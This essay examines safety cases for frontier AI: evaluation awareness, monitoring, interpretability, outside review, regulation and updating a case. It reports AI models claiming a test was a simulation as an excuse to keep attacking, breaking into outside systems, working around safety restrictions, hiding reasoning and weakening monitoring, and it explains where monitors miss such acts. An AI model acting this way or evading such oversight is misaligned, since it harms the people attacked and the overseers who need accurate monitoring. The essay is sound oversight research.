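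Anthropic changed its mind after restarting the model at points in the transcript and editing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made a simulation less likely, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence unambiguously showed that the system was real. Anthropic also showed outputs from the incident to copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5's belief in a simulation therefore seems to have been at least partly an excuse for finishing the task.

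*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated versions of the UK AISI incident. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems.

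Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a developer has an incentive to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model knew it was a test, but would rarely dismiss a good result for the same reason.

Editing the evidence and rerunning the model is much better evidence than reading its reasoning, because it shows what changes the model's behaviour. But it works best once investigators know which moment to examine. Routine oversight by automated monitors that read reasoning is harder. Anthropic found that a new set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although they caught the other incidents.

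Written reasoning may also become less useful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. A safety case that relies on written reasoning should therefore include a test of whether the new model's reasoning is still informative, instead of citing results for an older model.

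### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what the model writes. Before the incidents became known, Anthropic had used such methods to find that Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. That was a useful warning, because knowingly breaking a rule calls for a different remedy than misunderstanding it.

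Internal evidence was less decisive in the investigation of the PyPI incident, where it "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated. Researchers can identify a pattern inside a model associated with an idea such as "this is a test", but the pattern may also appear with related ideas, such as fiction or an exam question. They can also miss an idea they didn't think to look for. Internal inspection can still support a specific claim. For example, if suppressing a model's awareness of a test leaves a good result unchanged, that is evidence that the awareness did not cause the result. No existing method can search a whole model and establish that it contains no harmful goal.

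### More realistic tests, and evidence from use

Testers can also try to make tests harder for a model to recognise. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Realistic tests also cover more situations, because real work contains confusing, half-finished ones that tidy test environments leave out.

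After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The result is therefore good evidence of an improvement in this simulation but ambiguous evidence about real systems. Anthropic suggests that updated training made the newer models better, but it and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

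A completely realistic test would need real systems and real people, and UK AISI's incident shows why that is dangerous. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, which makes the tests safer but probably easier for models to recognise. Developers can reduce the conflict between safety and realism by copying real company systems into a closed environment, or by replaying records of real tasks up to the point where the model has to choose.

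Observing real use avoids this problem, as long as the developer starts with limited access. OpenAI, for example, tests its models and also monitors them during internal use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that the model worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no long-term deception. This is better evidence about ordinary office work than any sandbox score, although the figure includes only the cases the monitors caught.

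A developer can use such records to justify giving a model more access step by step, if people can repair the damage from a mistake at each step. Before giving a model access that would let a single action cause a catastrophe, the developer would need controls that work even if the model misbehaves, because a clean record with less access can't show what the model would do with more.

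## Review, challenge and updating

After gathering its evidence, a developer must convince someone who didn't write the case, and then notice when a change in the model or the world makes the case false. Both are hard for frontier AI because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and changes the system every few weeks.

### Reviewing a finished case

In the invented biological-weapons case from earlier, a developer claims that its model adds no more than one attack by a novice in 10,000 years. A reviewer should begin with the scope. Engineers draw a system boundary around the things the developer is responsible for. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that if the boundary is too small, the case misses some risks, and if it is too big, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. The reviewer would ask whether the boundary includes the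 search tools the model can use and the support staff who restore banned accounts. Long adds that engineers usually consider harm from intended use, so a reviewer who learned the job on cars or reactors has to remember that this case is about people trying to defeat the system.

The reviewer also has to establish that the developer tested the system it is selling. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm this or check that the test transcripts are complete. Tang compares AI models with operating systems, where each component normally has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could give reviewers hashes of the model's weights and filters before testing, so they could later check whether the files had changed. Reviewers would still need access to the servers to confirm that the public service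 uses those files.

Next, the reviewer traces each claim to its evidence and reads that evidence, which the independent adviser on the Nimrod failed to do. In a long case, the reviewer can read everything that supports the essential claims and a random sample of the rest. If a case cites 200 documents and ten of them don't support their claims, a random sample of 40 has a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten.

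Raw results can also support a different conclusion from an accurate summary. The developer in the example reported that its red team needed an average of three days to get each dangerous request answered. Suppose nine of the ten testers needed one day and the tenth needed 21. The average would be correct, but a novice as skilled as a typical tester would need only one day, and the added risk would be more than four times the limit.

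To find missing hazards, the reviewer should list ways the release could cause harm before reading the developer's list, because it is hard to think of new hazards after reading someone else's. Staff who handle abuse reports can add to the list, since they see how people misuse the product.

The reviewer can't repeat every test, so it makes sense to repeat those most likely to change the decision. Here, that is the red team's attack, because halving the time it took would raise the added risk eightfold. The reviewer should use different testers and requests the developer hasn't seen, and should attack the public service.

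Every objection goes into a log with the developer's answer and the evidence for it. An independent reviewer has to decide whether each answer is good enough, because the log is of little use if the author of the case can close objections alone. The reviewer then compares what is left of the argument with the acceptance criterion. The decision may be to accept the case, reject it or accept a narrower version, such as six months of access for vetted users. The written decision should list any objections that are still open.

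### OpenAI's guidelines for its training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, so review would start before a model is finished. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and it is how agents learn to carry out long tasks.

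In its guidelines on frontier AI training safety, OpenAI writes that the documentation would "ideally" reach the level of a safety case, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, overstates this by describing the guidelines as requiring companies to submit a safety case before such training.

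*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in more detail. Once the training team has written its case, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might undermine the case, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

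The dissent report is the most useful part of this process. It gives one person the job of finding what is wrong, and its independent risk estimate is harder to dismiss than a list of worries. But the dissenter works for the same company and may depend on the same managers for promotion.

The vetoes probably add less protection than they seem to. The leaders read the same documents and feel the same pressure from competitors, so they will often miss the same flaws. If each of three leaders would miss a serious flaw half the time, all three would miss it one time in eight if they judged independently, and more often if they tend to make the same mistakes. According to IT之家, the research leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them reason to take the case seriously but also to prefer one that looks good. 卜 mentions no level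 of risk at which a leader should use the veto, so two leaders could apply quite different standards.

OpenAI also wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. This is stricter than the procedure it described in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under that procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaced suspicious activity. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary and staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. That procedure rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it could leave an agent running for an hour. The automatic pause deals with alerts that nobody sees, but it doesn't help if someone acknowledges an alert and then fails to investigate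 it properly.

On the day IT之家 reported the guidelines, it also reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models. The company cited a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

OpenAI had already paused some training that summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, pending more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. These pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will accept expensive delays when its safeguards look inadequate, but weaker evidence that it will do so before something goes wrong,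 because the August pause followed an attack on another company.

### Published reports and outside reviews

Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders something more concrete to criticise than a description of a process. For example, a reader can disagree with the August report's judgment that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

Outside reviewers have tested some of Anthropic's conclusions. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its developers' work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but had reservations about parts of the argument. Those reservations are useful because a conclusion that is correct for one model may not hold for the next if the argument for it is weak. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers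 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the finding of a significant acceleration raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for new regulation. Outside reviews can therefore draw wider attention to a risk as well as check a company's conclusions.

Google DeepMind conducts safety-case reviews before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The final decision stays inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists the Google DeepMind councils that may review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At the time, Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory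 Group reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly 80 working days. The reviewers found undefined terms and missing side-claims, which a careful reader can spot without testing the model. Checking whether the evidence is right takes more time and much more access.

### What reviewers need from the company

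OpenAI is trying out a deeper kind of review. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they work full-time, that is about 500 working days. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

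- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a search that found no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. Apollo should therefore publish its conclusions on both claims together.

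METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't independent review.

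The access is better than most outside evaluators have had, though it falls well short of an employee's:

| What a reviewer needs | Why | What OpenAI's pilot offers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and versions from during training | To test claims directly | Selected versions for Apollo and METR |
| Complete records | To see whether the company left out bad results | For METR, transcripts and monitoring records from one large run |
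| Conversations with staff | To learn what the documents omit | For Apollo, approved employees; it must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others who approach it |
| Internal messages | To find doubts that never reached the safety case | No access to the company's Slack |
| Freedom to publish | To stop the company from hiding a bad finding | For Apollo, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

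Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rule about conversations is the most worrying. If an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI dropped an embarrassing test result, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what was missing. Cruise's regulators learned what the company had left out only because they could obtain the full video. A reviewer of an AI company needs similar access to original records.

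*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But if a finding undermines the case for a release, the assessor should be able to immediately tell whoever decides on the release, even if the public learns about it later.

Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted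 less. Reviewers of AI models have the same incentive to please a client, so a regulator could copy all three changes, although a judgment about a model is harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

People inside the company need protection too. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. This doesn't establish why OpenAI fired them, but whatever the reasons, the firings may make other employees less willing to talk to reviewers.

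### Proposals for public verification

In November 2026, two reports proposed a larger role for governments in checking companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is about how California should implement SB 53. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they know the most about their models. Government bodies then verify their claims. The report argues that California will need a stronger system of evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

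The British Commons committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, goes further, because the committee also wants powers to halt deployment. If a verifier without those powers finds a serious flaw and the company disagrees, the verifier can only expose the flaw and hope that the company, its customers or a court will react. That may be too slow to prevent irreversible harms, so the committee's position on powers is better. But California's approach is easier to start with, and a regulator that has spent a few years checking claims would be better prepared to use stronger powers.

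Either approach needs skilled people who don't depend on the developers, and there are few of them. One of the writers of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. A regulator would have trouble finding reviewers with no past or future interest in the companies they judge, though these ties don't show that the report is biased. Buhl and colleagues urged governments in 2024 to help build a field of third-party reviewers, and the shortage has become more urgent since then.

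### Whether safety cases harm judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects that writing safety cases harms a company's reasoning. Leveson's similar criticism was mostly about engineers who look for evidence that supports a conclusion, but the harm could spread beyond them. Once a company has told a regulator that its model is safe, an employee who doubts this threatens the release and perhaps the company's legal position. Managers may repeat the claim until they believe it more firmly than the evidence justifies.

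Engineers in older industries have tried to limit this by having one person write a case and another challenge it, as OpenAI did with its dissent report. Some also have authors start from the risks, which was the aim of Haddon-Cave's "risk cases". In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", a small sign that a company can publish a conclusion against its own interest.

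A company could test whether the objection applies to it by counting how often work on a safety case delayed a training run, changed a safeguard or led to a veto. If ten cases in a row changed nothing, the company was probably writing them to justify decisions it had already made. The objection is strong against companies that have no outside reviewers, but it is a weaker argument for having no safety case, because without one managers would still want to release the model and critics would have less to examine.

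Bowen and colleagues raise a different problem, that one compelling case can end testing too early. A reviewer persuaded by a good argument may stop looking for faults, and any left undiscovered are just as dangerous as before.

One remedy is to set the minimum amount of testing before anyone sees the results. Another is to estimate how many weaknesses remain, using a method that software inspectors borrowed from biologists who count wild animals. Suppose two red teams work separately on the same safeguards. One finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with six found by both. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 10 are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which gives a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain.

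If the teams had only two weaknesses in common, the same calculation would give a total of 60, with 40 still to find. Testing should then continue, however convincing the case is. Even the smaller estimate may be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the difficult ones.

Reactor operators and makers of driverless vehicles keep checking their safety cases after a regulator has accepted them. Bowen and colleagues are right to worry that people will file a safety case away like a certificate once they have it. The problem is smaller if acceptance expires and the developer has to keep looking for evidence against its claims.

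### When to reopen a case

A developer should decide in advance which events will reopen the case. For the biological-weapons example, the list might look like this:

| Event | Claim in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains a new tool, such as a specialised biology database | The tests covered all the help a novice could get | Keep the tool off until testers have tried it |
| The developer fine-tunes the model | The tests apply to the current version | Repeat the main capability and safeguard tests |
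| Someone publishes a jailbreak | The safeguards slow novices down enough | Restrict risky answers while engineers repair the fault |
| Researchers find a better elicitation method | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Retest the model, even if it hasn't changed |
| Staff loosen a filter | The red team's results still hold | Have a red team attack the new filter |
| More people attempt attacks than expected | The added risk is below the limit | Recalculate the risk and narrow access if necessary |

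Better elicitation is the easiest to overlook, because the product stays the same while the evidence about it gets worse. OpenAI responded to new evidence of this kind in August. After determining that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluation runs to all use of the model with tools. The company estimated that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it monitors.

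A problem in one model can also undermine the case for another, because developers use models to produce training data and to grade other models' answers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to identify all such uses of a misaligned model so that it can remove the effects. If a model that rewarded cheating had graded its successor's answers during training, the developer would have to reopen the successor's case.

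Many small changes can together make a safety case unreliable. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a month to a model's instructions, filters and software, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a claim in the safety case false. After a year, there is a 45% chance that at least one claim is false. Nobody would write a new safety case for each change, so the developer also needs to review the whole system at regular intervals.

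If the model stays in full use while staff spend two months revising the case, reopening the case protects nobody during that time. A developer can pause a training run fairly easily, but customers may depend on a released model. The developer can often remove the affected tool or restrict the risky requests instead of taking the whole model offline, and it should practise doing so before it has to.

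### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes automating part of this work with two methods adapted from driverless vehicles. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check against the current system, and attaches safety performance indicators to the claims, such as the number of times the car brakes hard in the driverless taxi example.

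In the biological-weapons case, the developer has to repair a published jailbreak within six days to stay below the limit. Suppose the software reads repair times from the company's records and finds that one repair took nine days. It marks the six-day claim as doubtful, follows the links up to every claim that depends on it, and alerts the people responsible. They decide whether to hire more engineers, narrow the scope or restrict the model. Without the software, the engineers might know that the repair was late but not realise that the safety case depended on repair speed.

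Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a template about cyberattacks. This shows that developers could build such a system, but not that the system would prevent accidents in a working company. The software also can't detect whether the original argument was sound. If the argument omits a hazard, no indicator will measure it, and every claim may appear to hold until the harm occurs.

If the thresholds are too strict, staff will get so many alerts that they start to ignore them, and if they are too loose, the warning will come too late. The data also has to be trustworthy. OpenAI reportedly wants to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use. A dynamic safety case would need the same protection for its measurements, since OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's monitoring while following routine instructions.
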